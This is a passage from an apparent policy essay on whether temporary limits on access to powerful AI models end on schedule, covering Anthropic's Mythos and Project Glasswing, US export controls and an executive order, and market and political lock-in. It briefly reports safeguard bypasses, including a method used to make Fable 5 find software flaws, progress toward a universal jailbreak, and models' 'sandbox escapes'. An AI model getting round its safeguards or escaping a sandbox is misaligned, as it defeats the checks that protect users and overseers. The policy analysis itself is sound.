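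OpenAI used the nine months to study the risks of each version before publishing the next, and hoped the public would meanwhile become more suspicious of what it read. Four research groups received early access to look for misuse, bias and ways of detecting the model's text. In August, OpenAI (2019) gave the limit a rough end date, saying it planned to release the largest version "in a few months" unless a partner's findings or misuse of the third version changed its mind.

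When the date came, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, but the defences were not ready. One partner had found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest version's text, which the company considered too little for a detector used alone. But the limit no longer did much to restrict access to such models, because students had built and published a similar one and other developers had released larger ones. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because motivated people could replicate the model. They also acknowledged that their monitoring of public forums could have missed misuse by governments and sophisticated criminals.

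### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's limit on access to Claude Mythos Preview began on 7 April 2026. The company gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) judged extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off, while remarking that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz.

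Anthropic did not plan to sell Mythos Preview itself to the public. It made the release of other models of the same class depend on better safeguards rather than on better-defended software. It gave no date, did not say what test result would be good enough, and named no outside judge. Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that defending the world's computer systems might take years, so a limit that lasted until the defences were ready could have lasted years.

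On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The programme then had about 200 members, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

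In the same announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a general release. One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described the new safeguards as "now robust enough for a general release".

The safeguards were probably almost finished when Anthropic wrote that they did not exist. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on them in the month before the launch, and outside testers had been attacking them for weeks. Anthropic also seems to have accepted less precise safeguards than it wanted. On 2 June it described the challenge as making them both strong and precise. A week later, to get the model out quickly, it released safeguards that it admitted were too broad. For example, they sent most questions about biology and chemistry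 to a weaker model.

Financial motives may also have influenced the release. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that it came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to go public. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Nolan that the timing reflected greater confidence in the safeguards. No public evidence shows that the filing influenced the decision, but Anthropic had set the condition itself and was the only one to judge whether it had been met.

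The test results were good but incomplete. Participants in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses the safeguards across a wide range of tasks, in more than 1,000 hours of attempts, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic had never published a pass mark, so outsiders could not tell whether these results met the condition it had set in April.

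Software defences had not caught up. In late May, maintainers had yet to patch most of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Releasing Fable 5 anyway was consistent with the stated condition, because attackers gain little from a model that will not help them attack. But Anthropic had lifted the limit on only some of the model's abilities, and kept it for hacking and for most work in biology and chemistry.

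### Who can use the restricted models now

Anthropic released Mythos 5 alongside Fable 5, but only to its Glasswing partners. Mythos 5 was the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic planned a programme for other security teams to apply, but Axios reported that the programme had no clear timeline. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the same split in September, when Fable 5.1 went on general sale and Mythos 5.1 was available only to vetted partners.

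Anthropic also widened access in two other ways. In August, its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that large business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but cannot instruct the model directly, so they cannot ask it to write an attack. In October, four months after the Fable 5 release, Anthropic opened applications for three tiers of access and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them.

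Mythos 5.2, the newest version, is still only for vetted security teams and life scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the public counterpart to Mythos as available to subscribers and developers. Both models cost $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) that the user sends and $40 per million that the model writes. Glasswing partners had to pay about three times as much for Mythos Preview once their free usage ran out.

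Eight months after the limit began, it is looser and access is easier to apply for, but Anthropic gives no date or condition for ending the vetting. Its stated reason is that models as capable as Mythos Preview could help people carry out cyberattacks or make dangerous weapons, which will still apply as defenders repair their software. The restrictions have also widened. Glasswing dealt only with hacking, but before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic decided that its existing, narrow filters against biological weapons might no longer be enough, and life scientists now have to pass vetting too.

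### The executive order of 2 June

The US government's first step was to ask for early access to new models. An early draft of President Trump's executive order would have given it up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House postponed a signing planned for 21 May over concerns that the order might make American companies less competitive, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. On 2 June, Trump signed a version with a 30-day maximum.

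The order covers models with advanced hacking skill. The director of the National Security Agency decides which ones qualify, using a classified test. Developers take part voluntarily, and the text says it does not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model. Its stated reason is that advanced AI creates "new national security considerations".

The 30-day limit in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* covers only the time the government may have a model before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order does not limit how long those partners may then have the model before the public does. If a developer gave the government a model on 1 March, trusted partners could have it by 31 March, but the order would allow the public release to come in April, a year later or never. The order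 also has no expiry date.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government imposed a much stricter limit. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive, issued under export-control powers, that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

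The administration feared that hostile actors could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government had learned of the method that Amazon's researchers used to make the model identify software flaws. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cites anonymous sources for another possible motive, the fear that a group linked to China might use the method to access Mythos, but nobody has confirmed this.

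Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It later reported that every model it tested, including its own small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit that Fable 5 had produced for Amazon. If so, switching off Fable 5 kept very little from attackers, though the government may have worried more about what a better bypass would reveal.

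Anthropic's account of the directive includes no date or condition for ending it. David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, came closest to stating one. InfoQ (2026) quotes him as hoping that Anthropic would fix the safety problem and that the government would then lift the control "as soon as possible".

Within days, security leaders called on the government to lift the controls, arguing that limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage (iTnews, *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*). The directive had taken Mythos 5 away from the organisations that Anthropic had chosen to protect critical software, but it did not cover Anthropic's other models. Glasswing partners could presumably go back to Mythos Preview, which was nearly as good. Defenders outside the programme lost only Fable 5, which already refused much of their security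 work.

The government let Mythos 5 return before the public model, even though Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. That order makes sense if the aim is to put defenders ahead of attackers. On 26 June, the government approved access for a set of American organisations that, according to MeriTalk, operate and defend critical infrastructure. Bove puts their number at over 100 companies and federal agencies.

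On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic had also trained a new filter against Amazon's method. In its own, longer list of commitments, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

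The new filter fits the condition Sacks had described, but it may not fully explain the reversal. Anthropic says government testers considered the old safeguards extraordinarily strong too. The Next Web reports that several outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and fear that foreign rivals would gain ground. The government has not confirmed this, and the public evidence does not show how much each reason mattered.

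Some effects lasted beyond 30 June. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when its other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones, could regain access to Mythos 5. The promises Anthropic made have no end date.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On the day the government approved the partial return of Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners instead of openly, as it had planned. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited preview and knew who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". Neither gave the government's reason or set a condition for ending the preview, though the stated aim was general release as fast as possible. The administration approved a broad launch 12 days later, according to an Axios report of 8 July quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration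 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

The executive order had given officials until the start of August to design the voluntary framework, so in June there was no finished procedure for such a request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. This inference about OpenAI's motives is plausible. The Center does not oppose all such limits and accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate.

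The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Several senators have written to ask for information. As long as the text remains secret, outsiders cannot know whether it sets a maximum length for a limited preview or whether officials are keeping to it.

### How much this record supports the fifth premise

| Limit | Imposed by | Stated end | Duration | Why it ended |
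|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-2 model withheld | OpenAI | "In a few months", barring misuse | 9 months | Little visible misuse, and others had similar models |
| No public access to Mythos-class models | Anthropic | Strong enough safeguards on the model | 9 weeks | Anthropic judged its safeguards strong enough |
| Vetting for Mythos models without full safeguards | Anthropic | None | 8 months so far | Still in force |
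| Government's early access to new models | White House | 30 days for each model, none for the policy | 6 months so far | Still in force |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | None in the directive as Anthropic described it | 18 days | New filter and promises from Anthropic, perhaps also outside pressure |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | None | 12 days | Government approval, with no published reason |

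The fifth premise is that whoever imposes a limit will lift it once the window ends. Four of these six limits did end, three within about nine weeks, so developers and governments do sometimes give up restrictions on AI. But four cases are few. Even if they were independent, the chance that a limit of this kind fails to end could be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. They are not independent, because three ended within a month of each other and two concerned the same model.

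Anthropic and OpenAI also had strong reasons to want those four limits gone, because they make money by selling models to the public, and the government was under pressure from an industry that it wants to lead the world. A limit that benefits whoever imposed it would be a harder test of whether temporary limits end. Vetted access to Mythos might be an example, since it lets Anthropic choose its customers, although they pay no more than the public pays for Fable 5.2.

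None of the six limits had a defensive milestone, so nobody has yet had to lift or keep one based on whether defences had caught up. Four of the limits ended because of a judgement about the model, a lack of visible misuse or an agreement with the government. All four could have ended the same way even if no one had patched any flaws. The other two are still in force, and no published rule sets a deadline for deciding whether to keep them.

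## Whether each new generation of AI starts the problem again

The public could face permanent restrictions on advanced AI even if developers and governments lifted every limit on schedule. This treadmill problem occurs if each model with new dangers arrives before the limit on the previous one ends, so that some limit is always in force. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June 2026, it predicted that later models would strengthen attackers and defenders in other fields too, and that it would face the same challenge again.

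### When limits overlap

If defences need more time to adapt to a dangerous new capability than passes before the next one arrives, some limit is always in force. If they need less, the share of time under a limit is the adaptation time divided by the time between new capabilities. With 24 weeks to adapt and one new capability a year, that would be a little under half the time.

Anthropic released models faster than that in 2026. Mythos 5 came nine weeks after Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5.2 came about 22 weeks after Mythos 5. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the latest release on 10 November. Both gaps are shorter than 24 weeks, the best head start in the two-flaw version of the game in *The Oracle's Gambit*. If Anthropic had given each model to defenders for 24 weeks before releasing it, the limits would have run as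 follows.

| Model | Limit begins | Limit ends |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 22 September 2026 |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
| Mythos 5.2 | 10 November 2026 | 27 April 2027 |

No limit lasts longer than 24 weeks, but together they run for 55 weeks without a break. Limits of 12 weeks would have left a ten-week gap between 1 September and 10 November, though Mythos 5.1, released in September, might have filled most of it.

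Counting releases exaggerates the problem, because not every release adds a new danger. Mythos 5 was only slightly better than Mythos Preview, so it may not have started a new window. The next clear step in hacking ability probably came from OpenAI, which announced on 1 September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but to reserve its strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers at first. The announcement came 21 weeks after Mythos Preview appeared, so a 24-week window would have had three weeks left. If defenders had needed a month less, there would have been a short period with no limit.

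Defenders were not ready by then. Five days before the Astra announcement, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

### Rolling delays and standing bans

Critics who warn that temporary limits will become permanent may mean either of two outcomes. One is a rolling delay, in which developers eventually release every model but the public stays a fixed time behind the people with early access. The other is a standing ban, in which a whole class of capability never reaches the public. When W exceeds g, the limits at first cause only a rolling delay.

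A standing ban worries critics of concentrated power more than a rolling delay does, because it leaves a capability with the same few organisations permanently. Toner also rejected this kind of ban when she opposed indefinite nonproliferation but accepted modest delays. Under a rolling delay, those organisations always have the newest model, which is a real advantage, but everyone else can eventually use, study and build on each model.

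A rolling delay turns into a standing ban if the wait for each model keeps growing. This could happen because the same people have to deal with every new danger. Suppose maintainers need 24 weeks to build defences against each new capability, can work on only one at a time, and face a new one every 20 weeks. The public waits 24 weeks for the first capability. The maintainers start on the second four weeks late, so the public waits 28 weeks for it, then 32 for the third and 52 for the eighth. Extra staff or better tools would stop the wait from growing.

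Some maintainers are already stretched. Firefox's team now spends 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). Mozilla can manage this, but a volunteer project may have no other work it can drop to make time for fixes.

The wording of a limit can determine whether each new model restarts the wait. Later models do not affect a developer's promise to release a model once defences can cope with that particular model. But if the developer promises to wait until defences can cope with AI-assisted attacks in general, every new model restarts the wait for all the earlier ones.

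Anthropic combines the two outcomes. It releases its general-purpose models to the public quickly, but its policy on the hacking and biology work that its safeguards block is close to a standing ban, with exceptions for vetted users.

Other developers make such a ban hard to sustain. Two Georgetown researchers argue in CyberScoop that access controls can only ever be temporary, and their argument is supported by the fact that GLM 5.3 nearly matches Mythos Preview at attacking browser engines. People with the hardware to run open models therefore face something more like a rolling delay than a ban, whatever Anthropic decides. A true ban would require governments to stop open releases too, including those from China.

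### How quickly new capabilities arrive

The time between one dangerous capability and the next is probably shrinking. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data.

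The estimate is uncertain. The public evidence for it is an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

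These differences affect whether the public gets a break between one limit and the next. Suppose dangerous capabilities used to arrive every 40 weeks (g = 40) and defences need 24. At the old pace, the public would have 16 weeks without a limit between windows. If progress is 1.4 times as fast, g falls to about 29 weeks and the break shrinks to about five. If it is twice as fast, g is 20 weeks and there is no break. The break disappears at about 1.7 times the old pace, which is well inside METR's range.

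This calculation assumes that dangers arrive at the same pace as general progress, which may not be true in every field. In August, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compared public records of discoveries that AI had helped to make. Discovery had accelerated sharply for software flaws and somewhat in mathematics, but had not changed dramatically for optimisations, which are more efficient ways to do a known task. A gap measured in hacking is therefore weak evidence about the gap in biology.

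A rolling delay also disadvantages the public more when progress is faster. If the pace of progress doubled, the same 24-week delay would leave people without early access using models twice as far behind in capability.

Progress could accelerate further over the next year, as METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment. If anything like that happened, a defence that takes months to prepare would not be ready before the next danger arrived.

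### Whether defenders gain ground between generations

Defenders do not start from nothing with each new model, because fixed flaws stay fixed and a later model should find fewer of the old ones. Firefox is the best test so far. Mythos Preview found 271 flaws there, and by November OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a newer model built for security work, had found 81 more, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

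The fall from 271 to 81 is encouraging because the newer model is probably stronger. But nobody has shown that the two companies searched equally hard, and some of the 81 may be in code that Mozilla wrote after April. The result also makes it harder to believe that one thorough search will be enough. Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, had said in April that defenders could "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

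Less repair work shortens only part of the window, because users still need time to install the patches. Suppose finding and repairing flaws takes ten weeks and installing the patches takes another nine. If the next generation creates only 30% as much repair work, the first part falls to three weeks and the total falls from 19 weeks to 12. Some improvements could save more time. For example, Anthropic suggests using its models to rebuild old programs in memory-safe languages, which prevent a whole class of programming errors, including ones that nobody has found yet.

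Another reason for optimism is that defenders with the newest model should be able to handle attackers who have only an older one. This advantage is much smaller once the defender publishes a fix, because even an older model can use the fix to find the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In those cases, users were still exposed after the defenders had used their better model.

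AI speeds up defence as well as attack, but it cannot speed up every step equally. If finding, patching and testing became ten times faster for the defender in *The Oracle's Gambit*, the defender's total time would fall only from about 19 weeks to 11, because shipping and installing the patch would still take ten weeks. If all the attacker's steps became ten times faster, the attacker's time would fall from seven weeks to five days. In this example, W cannot fall below ten weeks however good the models get, while g has no such minimum.

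Cotra finds the same pattern in AI research itself. AI may have had to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive to double the company's overall progress, because their experiments also need computing power, which AI does not increase in the same way.

People can shorten the slow steps without better AI. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports that Firefox moved to a faster release cycle in September. Mozilla also keeps the details of fixed flaws private until most users have the update. A browser can update itself overnight, but the minimum time is much longer for hospitals and power companies, whose systems must run continuously.

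In biology, W is so long that g hardly matters. A vaccine trial has to wait for participants to develop immunity and for any side effects to appear, however quickly AI designed the vaccine. If it takes twenty years to fit most buildings with air filtration, one new danger per decade is enough to keep a limit in force throughout. Anyone who proposes a temporary limit on biological capabilities until such defences are ready should therefore defend it as a standing ban for a generation, since that is what it would be in practice.

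### Cryptography as a new window

By December 2026, a window had also opened in cryptography. In a joint statement with OpenAI that month, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, and they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

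*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), and the administration reportedly asked the companies to pause the work, partly for fear that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them did. The joint statement does not mention a pause, and argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

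A single model can raise concerns in several fields as people discover what it can do, so fewer releases would not necessarily mean fewer windows. An early sign came in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that researchers had used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and to find a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use, but they came 16 weeks after the model's April release, when the concern had been hacking.

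Cryptography is also the field where a window is most likely to close permanently. The US standards agency, NIST, has already published "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics and do not have the newly found weaknesses. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, backed the US government's call to adopt these standards as soon as possible. Once an organisation has switched, attacks on the old mathematics no longer threaten its new messages, although they may still expose old messages that someone recorded.

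The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought this was an ideal time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already choosing replacements and could test them before relying on them. He thought this would not hold if AI undermined all the hard mathematical problems that cryptographers depend on. HAWK was itself designed to resist quantum computers, so the replacements can't be assumed secure, though NIST's published standards remain unaffected.

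The length of this window depends on how quickly people switch. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027, which still gives them up to 30 weeks from the announcement. They have more money and expertise than almost anyone else, so the window will likely last several years for the internet as a whole.

The companies have given no date or condition for relaxing the new safeguards. Migration away from the codes a model can break would be an obvious defensive milestone, since a model that can break only abandoned codes does little harm. If the safeguards stayed after that, they would amount to a standing ban on AI help with a class of research. An open-ended pause in the research itself would go further, because researchers who stop the work produce nothing to release later.

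Outsiders may not be able to tell whether officials have delayed a model or blocked it for good. VandeHei reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several unreleased models without saying so publicly, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. VandeHei approves of how the government handled the encryption findings, but the public would have the same difficulty with any secret decision, even a sensible one.

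### Evidence that would show the treadmill slowing

The treadmill slows if W falls or g rises, and it stops once W is smaller than g. If W is falling, repeat searches of the same old code should find fewer serious flaws each time, even though each search uses a stronger model and at least as much effort. The Firefox figures would be the start of such a series if the companies published how much computing power they used and which flaws were in older code. Shorter delays between a patch's release and its installation, particularly at slow organisations, would also be evidence that W is falling.

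The number of serious flaws that organisations disclose should also peak and then decline, as an optimistic essay by WeLiveSecurity (2026) suggests it might. It was still rising in July, when Epoch AI (2026) counted about 2,500 high- and critical-severity flaws from notable organisations, up from about 1,550 in June and about five times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. A later decline would be good news only if people were still searching as hard and the counting rules had stayed the same. Mozilla, for example, now publishes a separate notice for each memory-safety flaw its own team finds in Firefox, where it used to group them, so the total can rise while the browser gets safer.

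Evidence about g is harder to get from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could see one jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. The acceleration shows clearly only in data on unreleased models. An evaluator with inside access could publish the date on which each developer's internal models first passed a fixed set of dangerous-capability tests, without revealing how the models work. If those dates moved further apart, the treadmill would be slowing.

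Anyone could also record how long each restricted ability takes to reach the public. If the wait gets shorter with each generation, that would mean defenders are catching up, and if it gets longer, that would mean the rolling delay is becoming a ban. There is no first figure for hacking yet, because Anthropic has never released Mythos-level hacking ability to the public without safeguards.

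## Lasting market and political advantage from temporary limits

Even if all limits on AI access ended on schedule, some firms and officials might keep advantages they gained while the limits were in force. The more of this lock-in there is, the less it helps that the limits were temporary. A developer could keep its early customers, or use the restricted model to build a better one before rivals can. Officials who decided who got access could stay in the habit of making such decisions.

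### Early customers and the cost of switching

When a company adopts an AI model, its programmers connect the model to other software, its staff learn how to get good results, and its security department has to approve it. Switching to a rival means repeating some of that work. Customers who sign up while only one developer offers a capability may therefore stay after other developers offer it too. Later buyers may choose the same product because more tools work with it and more workers know how to use it.

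The economist Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled how an early lead can decide a whole market. Buyers arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. A buyer who prefers A, valuing it at a and B at b, and who gains r from each earlier adopter of the technology they choose, chooses B once B's lead exceeds (a − b)/r. From then on everyone chooses B, so its lead keeps growing.

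Suppose buyers give up their natural preference once the other technology is ten customers ahead. With no head start, A and B each have an even chance of taking the market. If a limit lets A sign up five customers before B can sell, A's chance rises to 75%, and with ten customers A is certain to win. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) adds that expectations can make lock-in more likely. A company might choose an approved model because it expects everyone else to.

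But buyers in Arthur's model never switch, whereas a company that uses AI models over the internet can often move to a different one with modest changes to its code. Arthur also found that both technologies can survive if the gains from popularity level off. An early lead in customers is therefore most likely to cause lock-in where switching is expensive and the leading product keeps improving with use.

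### How long early market positions last

Some early market positions have lasted a century. *Brand history, geography and the persistence of brand shares* (Bronnenberg, Dhar and Dube, 2009) compares brands of everyday groceries across the 50 largest US cities. Most of the brands it traces began in the late 1800s and spread slowly, so a coffee that arrived first in one city might have arrived second in another. Because the brands are the same everywhere, differences in market share between cities help separate the effect of arriving early from the effect of being better.

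*The Formation of Consumer Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg and Dubé, 2016) describes six industries for which the year each leading brand entered each city is known. The order of entry predicted which of the surviving brands sold more in a city, often a hundred years later. The paper also reports that, across 34 industries, a brand's market share was on average 20 percentage points higher in its home market than in one more than 2,500 miles away.

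The study covers only brands that survived, and it assumes that companies did not enter first where they expected to do best. Many early leaders disappear or fall behind. Bronnenberg and Dubé cite a study of 100 product categories in which only 23% of the leading firms of 1923 still led in 1997, although nearly half remained in the top five. Leads within regions may last longer than national figures like these show.

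A temporary limit on AI would give a much shorter head start. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2010) used the purchases of 38,000 households, some of whom had moved between states, to estimate how slowly buying habits fade. They then simulated a brand that has a market to itself for five years. To catch up, a rival would have to charge about 15% less for just over a decade, or over 30% less for two years. By the same equations, a rival charging 15% less would need roughly 15 months to undo a 24-week head start.

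In the same model, a one-year price cut in a market where both brands are already familiar has a long-run effect only 1.6% as large as its immediate effect. A limit is therefore more likely to create lock-in when most customers are choosing a product for the first time, as many buyers of AI security tools now are.

Habit probably matters less in AI than in groceries. Shoppers often cannot pick out their favourite brand in a blind taste test, but a company can test two models on its own work and see which does better. AI models also improve every few months, unlike coffee. But grocery shoppers have no contracts or software to replace, so the study does not show how long those would keep a business customer from switching.

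### Learning from use and building the next model

A developer can also learn from its customers. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a leading firm can use its data to improve its AI agents, attract more users with them, and collect more data. A strict limit on access weakens this loop by reducing the number of users. Project Glasswing had about 200 members, while Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people used Fable 5. A rival that sells a slightly weaker model to the public might learn more overall, although Glasswing's members probably taught Anthropic more about difficult security work. The advantage disappears once extra data stops improving the model or rivals can get equally useful data elsewhere.

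The partners gain too. In Mosk's comparison, large American firms with early access to Mythos Preview found far more flaws than the Chinese firms without it. This security gap should mostly close once the excluded firms get the model and can search their own code, and fixes to open-source software protect everyone who installs them. But a firm that suffers fewer break-ins may win customers from an excluded firm in the meantime, and those customers may not come back.

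A partner that could use the model for all its work would gain more. Sharp and colleagues point out that the quality and number of AI agents a firm can run multiply each other's effect. The partner could use the window to develop products that excluded rivals cannot yet build. This advantage lasts only if the products are hard to copy or the customers they attract are hard to win back.

A developer can keep using a model that it withholds from others. Suppose the model doubles the pace of the developer's research for six months while rivals continue at the old pace. Measured at the old pace, the developer makes twelve months of progress and the rivals make six, so it gains a six-month lead. Releasing the model afterwards lets rivals speed up too, but they start from behind. With a series of limits like those on the treadmill, the developer could add to its lead each time.

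The lead does not grow if rivals have equally good models, or if a shortage of computing power holds back everyone's research. The limit also does not account for all of the lead, because every developer can use a new model before releasing it. A limit adds to the lead only if rivals would otherwise have used the released model in their own research. This is still the most worrying route to market lock-in, because the developer keeps the progress it has made after the limit ends.

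### Powers that outlast the emergency

Economists who doubt that markets often get stuck with an inferior product argue that investors can profit by supporting a better one through its early losses. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, accepts that this argument has considerable merit for firms but finds it much less convincing for governments. An agency that performs badly seldom loses the people it serves to a rival agency. Politicians often think only as far as the next election, and most political institutions make existing rules hard to change. Officials can also use their authority to rewrite the rules and give themselves more.

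In AI, officials could gain this kind of power by asking to examine new models. If developers begin to wait for the government's approval, each day of waiting loses them sales, so officials can ask for promises in exchange for approval. Those promises may remain in place after the model is on sale, as Anthropic's did after the Commerce Department lifted its export controls.

Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, cites China as a warning. In 2022, its government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms, and in 2023 it added security assessments for public AI services. Regulators later withheld approval until they found a model's answers politically acceptable, which turned registration into a licence. Courts and elections make the same outcome less likely in the United States. Officials also lose most of their leverage if they have to apply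 a published test, or if a developer can release its model without their approval.

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued that emergencies had expanded the US government in a similar way. According to Econlib's summary of his 1987 book, federal powers shrank after the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War, but never to their previous level. The Mercatus Center reports that Higgs attributed this "ratchet effect" to the agencies, budgets and precedents that crises left behind, and to changes in what people expected of government. *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, by Higgs, credits William Graham Sumner with the underlying idea, a century earlier, that nobody can experiment on a society and then simply abandon the experiment.

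The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Econlib (2014), objects that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had only a mild depression, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Crises may therefore explain less of the growth of government than Higgs thought. Cowen's objection is weaker against the narrower claim that particular emergency powers can outlast the emergency. Limits on AI access are most likely to do so if they create a permanent office with its own staff and budget.

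Those who benefit from a limit can also lobby to keep it. A few approved firms may lose a lot if it ends, while the excluded firms are numerous, hard to organise and perhaps unaware of what they are missing. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that leading AI firms may prefer informal deals with the White House to laws that treat everyone alike. Within a day of the June executive order, the law firm A&O Shearman was advising companies to approach agencies early and position themselves as "trusted partners".

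Approved firms are less likely to lobby for renewal of the limits when they would earn more from open sales. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI went along with the limited preview of GPT-5.6 but said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

### Who got early access in 2026

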